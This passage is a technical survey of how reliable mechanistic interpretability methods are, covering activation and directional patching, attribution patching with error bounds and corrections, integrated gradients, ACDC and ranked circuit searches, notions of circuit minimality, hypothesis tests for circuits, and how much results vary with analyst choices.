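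Méloux and colleagues conclude that a component's effect is volatile rather than fixed. This is true of single prompts, but the average effect can still be measured precisely. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 independently drawn prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean. The average of 3.68 for patching all heads has a 95% interval of ±0.15, so it is known to within about 4%, even though that interval, with 1,000 pairs, implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 between pairs. Using more prompts also makes the average gradient estimate more precise, but that average may still differ from the average effect.

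Much of the instability arises later, when researchers turn scores into a circuit. Méloux and colleagues created 100 new datasets for each task by resampling the original prompts with replacement, and ran a gradient-based circuit search on each. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap across models and tasks was 0.56. Overlap ranged from 1.00 for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, where every resample gave the same circuit, to 0.33 for the instruction-tuned Llama on the years task.

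When a search uses a cut-off, small errors in the scores can change which connections it keeps. Suppose it keeps the ten highest-scoring connections, and the tenth and eleventh score 0.101 and 0.099, each with a standard error of 0.005. The scores are accurate to about 5%, but the two connections will often swap ranks. The index is also more sensitive to such changes when circuits are small. Many of the Mary-and-John circuits in the Llama experiments had around seven connections, and two circuits of seven that share five have an index of 5/9, or about 0.56. An average of 0.56 may therefore mean that most connections are stable and only a few change, a possibility Méloux and colleagues acknowledge.

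Their circuits from freshly generated datasets overlapped more (0.79) than circuits from resampled ones, which is puzzling because resampling is supposed to imitate drawing fresh data. On Mary-and-John prompts, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model 66% of the time after resampling and 15% of the time with fresh datasets. A gap that large suggests the two experiments differed in more than how the prompts were drawn, so the 0.56 may overstate the instability. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight model-task combinations for which they list resampling figures reaches it.

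### Patching a direction

If concepts correspond to directions rather than whole components, it makes sense to patch only a direction. The researcher sets the activation's projection onto that direction to its value on the contrasting prompt and leaves everything orthogonal to it unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, changes the output as desired.

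Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead. Their toy network has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 × the first + 2 × the second + 1 × the third, which equals its input, x. The first unit varies but has no influence on the output, and the second could influence the output but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

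If we now patch from input 5 into input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, we add 2 to each of them. This changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third unit. The patch activates the second unit, which is normally inactive, because the first unit differs between the two inputs, even though the first unit has no effect on the output.

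They found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to search one MLP layer for a direction that represents which name comes first. Patching along it from a sentence with the names in the opposite order reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP activation slightly increased the logit difference in favor of the right name. They could even find an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. But a direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect when they removed the part that has no effect on the name mover heads.

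Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as facts about how the network represents information. They apply the same test to the toy network's third unit, which carries the input to the output. After they discard the part of that unit's direction that doesn't affect the output, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct answer fails the test.

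The objection depends on whether the direction is rescaled after its ignored part is discarded. Wu and colleagues leave the remaining part at its shortened length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patches along directions of length one. At length one, the patch gives 5 again, but it also gives 5 for the misleading direction. This is because only one direction matters in a network with a single output, and discarding the ignored part turns every other direction into that one. Under either convention, then, the test cannot distinguish a good direction from a misleading one in the toy network. It has more power in GPT-2's MLP layer, whose output has 768 dimensions.

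Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's preferred name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The percentage reduction in logit difference can make a patch look more effective than it is. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has the rest, the logit difference falls by 50% but the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a single component that removes half of the difference is significant.

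The two groups mostly agree about what the patch does but disagree about whether its success shows how the model normally works. The whole-layer patch seems the strongest evidence on that question, because if the layer's normal activations conveyed the order of the names, replacing all of them should have pushed the model towards the wrong name.

### States that never occur naturally

More generally, patching can put the network into states it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is unavoidable when researchers patch individual coordinates often enough. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The same happens with every shape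 except a box aligned with the axes. Replacing a whole component avoids part of the problem, since the inserted activation did occur on the other prompt, but its combination with the remaining activations may still be new. In the max example, a = 0 with b = 1 occurs on neither prompt.

The measured effect is still correct, because the model does produce that output from the patched state. But departures from the states that natural inputs produce matter when someone uses the effect to explain normal behaviour. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures, which later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways that natural inputs do not. Which departures count as pernicious depends on the claim being made.

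Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often this happens by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. DAS then searched for a direction controlling the choice between "he" and "she". When the pathways were of a kind that pushes individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successful patches worked mainly through them. On this task, successes that relied on a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did, so an unusual-looking activation was not a warning sign.

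The results were much better in the unmodified models. No successful whole-activation patch relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range, and at most 0.8% of successful patches with learned directions did. The exception came when Liu and Chen barred the search from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B. About 30% of the successes on subject-verb agreement then looked suspicious.

In tests with planted pathways, this check caught 80% to 94% of the cases in which a pathway pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal. The check therefore gives good evidence that ordinary patching doesn't push single neurons out of range on these simple tasks, but almost no evidence about whether it produces abnormal combinations.

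### What an exact effect supports

A nonzero effect proves that a component can change the output under the stated conditions. A zero proves much less, because something else may have compensated. The wording of a finding can reflect these limits:

| Claim | Does patching support it? |
|---|---|
| "On this prompt, replacing this head's activation with its value on that prompt lowers the logit difference by 0.3." | Yes, exactly. |
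| "On prompts of this kind, the same replacement lowers it by 0.3 on average." | Yes, within a margin, if the prompt pairs are a random sample of that kind. |
| "This head does not matter." | No. The auditor would also have to patch it together with its possible backups. |
| "The model uses this direction to represent the order of the names." | Not from a successful patch alone. Later layers must also respond to the direction's normal variation. |
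| "Removing these five heads lowers the logit difference by the sum of their separate effects." | No. The auditor has to patch all five together. |

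## Attribution patching: a gradient estimate with a conditional error bound

Exact activation patching takes a separate model run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion patchable neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, on a single 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each one from a total of three passes through the model, but some estimates can be badly wrong.

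The estimate comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point using its value, slope and higher derivatives there. For the metric M as a function of one activation,

M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ + terms of second order and higher in δ

where ∇M(a) is the gradient at the original activation. Attribution patching keeps the slope term and drops everything after it, so it estimates the effect Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a) as

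Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers with slopes 2 and −1, and patching would change them by 0.1 and 0.3. The estimated effect is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives δ for every component, and one backward pass on the original prompt gives every slope. The number of passes stays the same however many components there are. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculates the saving for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, or 30,000 times less compute.

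Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, then checking them with more rigorous tools. On Mary-and-John prompts, the estimates were good for the outputs of heads and of most layers, but bad for the first MLP layer and the residual stream as a whole. A straight-line approximation should be least accurate for the residual stream, because replacing the whole stream is a very large change. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) later measured a median error in GPT-2 small of 5% for heads and 42% for the residual stream.

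### How important components get missed

In an early test on connections between components, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and exact effects in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The agreement was weak (R² = 0.27). The best-fit line had a slope of 0.53, from which they concluded that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. The slope doesn't support that conclusion, because an R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and at that correlation two sets of scores with equal spread would also give a slope of 0.52. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the estimates were generally smaller than the exact effects.

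Attribution patching fails with some metrics. KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones, is zero before any patching and can never be negative. It therefore starts at its minimum, where its gradient is zero, so attribution patching gives every component a score of zero.

Kramár and colleagues focused on false negatives, meaning important components with low scores. A researcher who patches the top-scoring components exactly will find any false positives among them, but won't check the components that scored too low to be included. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of false negatives.

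Attribution patching can underestimate an effect when attention is saturated. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−s)) for some score s. At s = −6, the weight is 0.002 and the curve is almost flat. If patching raises s to 2, the weight rises to 0.88, but extrapolating from the slope at −6 gives a rise of only 0.02. The method can also underestimate an effect when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate falls to 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

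Their improved method, AtP\*, fixes the first problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only after that step. For the second, it blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates, which makes accidental cancellation less likely to hide a component. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that AtP\* can still miss components, so they add a statistical test that patches random subsets of the components and compares the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't. The test gives an upper confidence limit on the largest effect that AtP\* missed, provided that the results are roughly normally distributed and that effects roughly add up, a condition that backup heads violate.

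### A bound on what the estimate leaves out

Zhang and Wang start from the part of the Taylor expansion that attribution patching drops:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change as the activation changes. The product δᵀHδ measures the metric's curvature in the direction of the patch, and Φ is the remainder.

The error bound depends on the curvature of the whole network after the patched component. For neurons, Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, which were larger than the errors in the uncorrected estimates.

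To limit the remainder, they assume that the metric is twice differentiable along the step from a to a + δ, and that its curvature changes no faster than a rate L₃ there. Then

|Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³ / 6

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate gives a second-order estimate, whose only error is Φ. A researcher can compute the correction without writing out the Hessian, by differentiating ∇M · δ once more.

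If the change is large, one can split it into K equal steps and recompute the slope and curvature at the start of each. Each step is K times shorter, so its error bound is K³ times smaller. Adding the bounds for all K steps gives a total error of at most L₃‖δ‖³ / (6K²), so doubling K cuts the bound to a quarter.

Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

which is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. They treat a score above 0.3 as a warning.

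The gradient estimate can succeed or fail when M = tanh, which is steep at 0 and flattens out as its value approaches 1. Suppose we patch the activation from 1 to 2 in one case and from 0 to 2 in the other.

| | From 1 to 2 | From 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.202 | 0.964 |
| First-order estimate | 0.420 | 2.000 |
| Second-order estimate | 0.100 | 2.000 |
| Two-step second-order estimate | 0.179 | 1.100 |
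| Reliability score | 0.76 | 0 |
| Limit on the second-order error, using the true L₃ | 0.111 | 2.67 |
| The same limit, with L₃ estimated from three points | 0.104 | 0.85 |

In the first case, the score correctly indicates that the first-order estimate is unreliable. The second-order estimate is off by 0.102, just inside the limit, and two steps reduce that error to 0.023.

In the second case, the first-order estimate is more than twice the true effect, yet the score is 0, the best possible value. The second derivative of tanh is zero at the starting point, 0, and the function curves only further along, so the second-order correction changes nothing. Zhang and Wang advise using the absolute error limit when the curvature term is zero. With the true L₃ of 2, that limit is correct but larger than the estimate.

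L₃ is easy to calculate for tanh, but for a language model it requires a proof of how fast the curvature can change along the whole step. A finite L₃ can reasonably be assumed to exist, because the usual transformer components are smooth under ordinary conditions, but knowing this is little help without its value. Zhang and Wang estimate the value by measuring curvature at the beginning, middle and end of the step. They acknowledge that the estimate may be too low, because three points can miss the stretch where curvature changes fastest. In the second tanh case, this procedure gives an error bound of 0.85, below the actual error of 1.04.

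The estimated limit held for 82% of 2,877 combinations of head and prompt in GPT-2 small and for 95% of 4,152 in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. A proved limit would have held for all of them. The theorem is a guarantee, but the limits that a researcher can compute are validated heuristics, with error rates measured on two small models. The failures in GPT-2 small clustered in the first layer, so an auditor has less reason to trust the limits there.

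### How accurate the corrected estimates are

Zhang and Wang's main accuracy measure takes the five components with the largest exact effects and divides the average error on them by the range of exact effects. These are some of their results for attention heads, including tasks where the model completes a fact or names a year later than the one in the prompt:

| Model and task | First-order error | Second-order error | Five-step error |
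|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary-and-John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary-and-John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary-and-John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2 small, later year | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The five-step version works very well on Mary-and-John prompts in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single correction makes the estimates much worse, because the patches are so large that the curvature at the start poorly predicts the rest of the step. The errors on factual prompts are harder to explain, because they should approach zero with enough steps, but going from one step to five barely reduces them. Either five steps are far too few for these prompts, or curvature isn't the main source of the error.

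In GPT-2 small, head L4H11 helps detect the repeated name and has the seventh-largest effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would miss it. The reliability score of 1.32 indicates that this estimate is unreliable, and the second-order estimate of 0.404 moves the head up to 12th.

The score flags most bad estimates, but it also flags many good ones. On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. These figures imply that about 3% of the unflagged components also had errors above 50%.

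### Integrated gradients, and the cost of sharing passes

Taking more and smaller steps leads to integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed for scoring a model's inputs. They wanted to avoid the problem of flat slopes. If an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards, the slope at 2 is zero, although the input accounts for the entire rise. Their solution averages the slopes along the whole path. Applied to a patch, this gives

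Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ) · δ dt

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral equals the patching effect exactly. Attribution patching uses only the slope at t = 0. The impossibility theorem for attributions does not conflict with the integral's exactness, because the integral is used only to calculate the effect of this one change, not to predict the effects of others.

In practice, software averages a finite number of slopes. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were usually enough to get within 5%. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) notes that with T slopes taken at the midpoints of equal intervals, the error shrinks as 1/T², compared with 1/T for slopes taken at the endpoints. For tanh from 0 to 2, two midpoint slopes give 0.967, while the true effect is 0.964. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that estimates from midpoint gradients came close to the exact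 effect in its tests.

For one component, though, exact patching gets the same answer from a single forward pass. Integrating separately for each head takes a forward and a backward pass per head for every step. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task for Llama-3.1-8B with ten steps. Any correction that needs separate gradient passes for each component also takes more compute than exact patching, so corrections are useful mainly when components can share passes.

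Sharing passes across activations changes what the scores measure. Suppose a network's output is a × b, with both activations equal to 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. Patching either activation alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has an exact effect of −1. Attribution patching gives the same values, since each slope is 1 and each change is −1. EAP-IG, a shared version of integrated gradients, moves all the activations along the path together. The slope for a is the current value of b, which falls from 1 to 0 and averages ½, so a gets a score of −½, and so does b by symmetry. The two scores add up to −1, the effect of patching both at once, so they divide up a joint effect rather than measure individual ones.

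The fast second-order correction has a similar problem. Zhang and Wang describe computing it for all components together and then reading off each component's share. That share also includes cross-terms for the component's interactions with all the others. In the a × b example, the cross-terms change the correct −1 to −½. The error bound applies to patching one component while the rest stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a correction that includes these terms.

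### Correcting many estimates with a few exact measurements

When the reliability score flags a component, the simplest remedy is to patch that component exactly. Guided-AP, introduced in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), gets more out of each exact measurement by using the errors found in some estimates to correct the others.

On a single prompt, many components' errors tend to have the same sign. Guided-AP patches a small representative sample exactly, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimates for all unpatched components. It uses the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates. The median works better than the mean because a few errors are huge. If five sampled errors are −0.02, −0.02, −0.03, −0.03 and −0.90, the median is −0.03 and the mean is −0.20. Adding the mean would distort most of the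 estimates.

The guarantee relies on random sampling and doesn't require smoothness. With n randomly sampled errors, the sample median lies between the ½ − t and ½ + t quantiles of all the errors with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2nt²). For example, with 64 samples and t = 0.17, the median lies between the 33rd and 67th percentiles with at least 95% probability. Zhang and colleagues use this to bound how much worse the correction is than the best possible single shift. Researchers can ensure that the sample is random much more easily than they can prove a value of L₃. But the theorem doesn't bound the error of any particular component, so one with an unusual error could still go unnoticed.

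The gains are useful but moderate. In Gemma-2-9B, the average error with 256 exact measurements per layer was 17% to 26% lower than when using the same computing time for exact patches of the largest estimates. The remaining errors added up to about 1% of the total size of the effects.

The correction required a representative sample of components. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the correction increased the average error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on Mary-and-John prompts in Gemma-2-9B.

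Guided-AP can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to correct its estimate of that component's average effect on new ones. This reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual prompts in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52% on Mary-and-John prompts in one of those models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to selection bias, since they had taken the calibration measurements where the estimates were largest. A correction that works for one task can therefore increase the error on another, and an auditor would need new exact measurements to find out whether it had.

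### Why accurate scores do not make a circuit faithful

Even if all these corrections made every component's score equal its exact effect, the highest-scoring components could still form a circuit that fails to reproduce the behaviour. Each score comes from changing one component while the others stay intact, but the usual test of faithfulness, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues define it, replaces everything outside the circuit at once.

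As in the earlier max(a, b) example, separate effects need not add up to the joint effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured the gap for eleven name mover heads and backups in the Mary-and-John circuit. Their separate effects add up to 0.67, but switching them all off changes the metric by 1.30. For a random set of the same size, the effects roughly add up, so the sum is least reliable for the components an investigator cares about. First-order estimates can't capture this gap because they discard interactions, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out.

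Circuits built from attribution patching scores can perform very badly. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) used these scores to build circuits for the Mary-and-John task. The smallest one that contained at least 90% of the components in the published circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. On subject-verb agreement, a circuit from the same method overlapped heavily with one from exact patching but performed much worse, probably because it lacked one connection, from the input to the first MLP layer.

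Bad estimates may explain part of those failures. *FlyHack* (2026) compares attribution patching scores with exact individual effects in a model of the fly's visual system with 604 connections. Its test removed every connection outside a chosen set and checked whether the model still detected the direction of motion. The model needed all 604 connections to pass when they were ranked by attribution patching scores, and a median of 320 when they were ranked by exact effects. That is a large improvement, but a set with more than half of the connections is still too big to be a compact explanation.

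Testing a finished circuit takes little compute by comparison. Once a researcher has saved the activations from the contrasting prompt, replacing everything outside the circuit requires one forward pass per prompt pair, regardless of the model's size.

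## ACDC and other circuit searches: what a discovered circuit guarantees

Finding a circuit is much harder than testing one. Most searches treat a circuit as a set of connections between components, called edges. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which gives 2^32,491 possible sets. Every search therefore examines only a tiny fraction of these sets, and its guarantee depends on how it chooses which ones to examine.

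The best-known search is ACDC, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It needs a set of prompts that show the behaviour, a contrasting prompt for each, and a threshold τ. It then works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the whole network as the circuit.
2. Take the component nearest the output and pick one of the edges that feed into it. Replace what that edge carries with its value on the contrasting prompt.
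3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, averaged over the prompts. If it has risen by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, put the edge back.
4. Repeat for the other edges into that component, then move one component further from the output, and continue to the input.

In one run on 50 Mary-and-John prompts from a single template, with a threshold of τ = 0.0575, ACDC finished in eight minutes and kept nine attention heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit. With a threshold of about 0.004, it kept 443 edges, including edges to many heads outside that circuit. Results also depend on the metric ACDC uses. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC's edges matched the published ones, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0.5 for guessing. The score was 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference.

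The result can also depend on the order in which ACDC tests the edges. In the earlier max(a, b) example, suppose ACDC tests a first. Removing a doesn't change the output because b is still there, so ACDC drops a. Removing b would now change the output, so ACDC keeps b. If ACDC tests b first, it keeps a instead. Conmy and colleagues found the same problem in a tiny transformer they built to compute OR. An auditor who disabled the circuit ACDC found would therefore leave a working backup.

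### A bound too loose to use

ACDC does come with a bound of sorts. The divergence starts at zero, because the circuit starts as the full model. Each permanent removal raises it by less than τ, and an edge that ACDC puts back leaves it unchanged. So on the prompts used in the search,

final divergence < τ × (number of edges removed)

For GPT-2 small with τ = 0.01, removing nearly all 32,491 edges gives a limit of about 325 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). A circuit that ignores the prompt and gives all of the roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability diverges from the full model by at most ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. The limit is about thirty times larger, so it allows a circuit much worse than this one. To guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats, τ would have to be about 0.000003.

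Actual divergences are far smaller than the limit. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with τ = 0.095 on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. It removed 1,343 of 1,377 edges, so the limit was about 128 nats, but the measured divergence was 1.2. Even that was too much for this task, because the full model scored the right variable name 0.48 above the wrong ones on average, while the circuit scored it 1.7 below them.

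Small losses can add up when many edges each carry a little of the same signal. Suppose the output is a × b, where b is the sum of 100 small inputs, and all the activations are zero on the contrasting prompts. ACDC tests a and b first and keeps both. It then removes the inputs to b one by one, because each removal raises the divergence by slightly less than τ. At the end b is zero, so the output is too, and the divergence is close to 100τ. The circuit still contains a, which no longer affects the output, so an edge's presence in an ACDC circuit shows only that removing it mattered when ACDC tested it.

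As it runs, ACDC computes the circuit's divergence from the full model on the search prompts, so the bound isn't needed to measure how good the final circuit is on them. For other prompts of the same kind, a researcher can run the finished circuit on a fresh random sample and apply the statistical bound for averages, using a metric with a known minimum and maximum. This guarantee comes from the test, so it would be the same for a guessed circuit.

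### Searches that rank the edges

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge. Most newer searches score all the edges first, often by attribution patching, and then keep the ones with the highest scores. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. The search scores every edge on every prompt, averages the scores over the prompts, and adds edges from the top of the list until the circuit reaches a target level of faithfulness, generally at least 80%, on prompts that it did not use for scoring. They define faithfulness as

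(m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m is the average logit difference and "empty" means that every edge carries its value from the contrasting prompt. The full model scores 1 and the empty circuit scores 0.

These searches lack even ACDC's loose bound because they never test edges one at a time. The final check is much more informative because it measures the whole circuit on new prompts, but it doesn't show whether another circuit, perhaps a much smaller one, would also have passed.

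EAP-IG, the shared version of integrated gradients, averages the slopes over many small steps and multiplies the average by the activation's total change. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead multiplies each slope by the activation's change during that step. The paper proves that when a network's output is a sum of separate branches, the resulting scores always rank the branches by their true patching effects, while EAP-IG's scores may not.

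In a network that sums two separate branches, EAP-IG and the new method can rank the branches differently. Suppose the input x goes from 0 to 1. The first branch has the activation x² and squares it, so its true effect is 1. The second has the activation x and multiplies it by 0.8, so its effect is 0.8. The first branch's slope with respect to its activation is 2x², which averages ⅔ along the path, so EAP-IG scores that branch at 0.67 and ranks it below the second. The new method gives the correct scores, 1 and 0.8. Real networks aren't sums of separate branches, so for them the theorem is only a reason to prefer one heuristic to another. In practice, when circuits were found from different samples of the same prompts, they overlapped at least about as much under the new method as under EAP-IG.

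### Four meanings of "minimal"

Papers often call a circuit "minimal", and the word can mean very different things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

XOR (⊕) gives 1 when two values differ and 0 when they match, so a value combined with itself cancels out. The network combines all six components with ⊕. Everything except v₁ cancels, and the output is x₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if it outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs.

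| Kind of minimality | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it. | All six components. Removing v₁ breaks the circuit, though removing v₆ does not. |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it. | v₁, v₂, v₃. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which still works. |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it. | v₂, v₄ |
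| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components. | v₁ |

Quasi-minimality is a very weak property, since the whole network can have it. A greedy search, which removes one component at a time whenever the rest stays faithful, does only a little better in this example. Whatever order it tries the components in, it removes v₆ and then stops with five components, because removing any one of them changes the output, even though a single component would be enough.

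Hadad and colleagues prove that a greedy search ends at a locally minimal circuit if it keeps going through the components until removing any one of them would make the circuit unfaithful. A single pass guarantees only that the search visits a quasi-minimal circuit along the way. It is guaranteed to end at a subset-minimal circuit only if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network violates this condition, because adding v₂ to the faithful circuit v₁ makes it unfaithful. Language models can violate it too. GPT-2 small has "negative" heads that lower the right name's logit, so adding one to a circuit can make it worse. Hadad and colleagues get monotonicity by requiring a circuit to match the model over whole continuous ranges of inputs and patches, which they can check only for small image classifiers.

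These theorems assume a fixed pass-or-fail test for the whole circuit. ACDC instead tests how much the divergence rises at each step, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. The a × b example shows that ACDC's circuits need not be minimal in any useful sense.

Stronger kinds of minimality also take far more computation. To find a quasi-minimal circuit, a search can fix an order for removing the edges. The full network is faithful and the empty one isn't, so some removal in that order must break the circuit. Binary search finds such a removal in about 15 checks for GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. One greedy pass takes 32,491 checks, and repeating passes until no more edges can be removed takes up to about 500 million.

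Finding the smallest circuit is harder still. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that many versions of this search problem are intractable for simple networks, meaning that under standard assumptions no algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. Many remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough. These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be easier. When faithfulness is monotonic, Hadad and colleagues can compute a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. They look for small sets of components whose removal breaks the network, since any faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each such set. In some of their runs, the size of the greedy circuit matched this bound, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

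A network can have more than one subset-minimal circuit. The toy network has five: v₁ alone, and any pair of v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Unlike v₁, the pairs compute x₂ by cancelling x₁. A researcher who knows only that a circuit is faithful and subset-minimal therefore can't tell which computation it represents, which means the mechanism isn't identifiable, in the sense introduced earlier, from that evidence.

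### Testing a circuit someone has already found

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, leave the search aside and test the finished circuit. Three of their tests are strict:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should score higher than the full model about half the time, give or take 10 percentage points.
- **Independence.** If a researcher patches the circuit away, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
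- **Minimality.** Removing an edge from the circuit should do more damage than removing an edge that the researcher has just added at random.

Two circuits that a compiler had built into small transformers passed all three tests. Of the circuits that researchers had found in trained models, the one for copying repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for Python documentation passed only minimality. The published circuits for Mary-and-John prompts and for naming a later year failed all three. Removing about 20% of the edges from the Mary-and-John circuit, or about half from the later-year circuit, hardly changed how well it matched the model.

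The null hypothesis in each strict test is that the circuit is good, and a good circuit has a 5% chance of failing. A failure is therefore evidence against the circuit, but a pass may only mean that too few prompts were used to expose a problem. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss bad circuits. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences between the circuit's scores and the model's. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 5 above it on half the prompts and 5 below it on the rest passes.

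Two looser tests assume that a circuit fails unless the evidence shows otherwise. To pass the sufficiency test, it must be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. Showing this with a sample of 100 random circuits and a 5% error rate requires it to beat at least 96 of them. The Mary-and-John and later-year circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the full model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary.

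A circuit passes the other loose test if removing it does more damage than removing random edges. Removing either of the same two circuits did more damage than removing everything, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern in the Mary-and-John circuit. Heavy damage from removing a circuit is therefore poor evidence that the circuit contains the whole mechanism.

### Would a second analyst find the same circuit?

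An audit is worth little if another competent auditor would reach a different conclusion. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system", and a circuit seems a natural way to describe that logic. Mahale measured how much such a description would depend on the analyst's choices.

The study ran searches based on attribution scores on GPT-2 small, using Mary-and-John prompts. It combined seven scoring objectives with seven ways of replacing activations, up to four kinds of contrasting prompt, four metrics, three thresholds, two versions of the prompts and five random samples of them. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. One scoring objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 produced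 a result.

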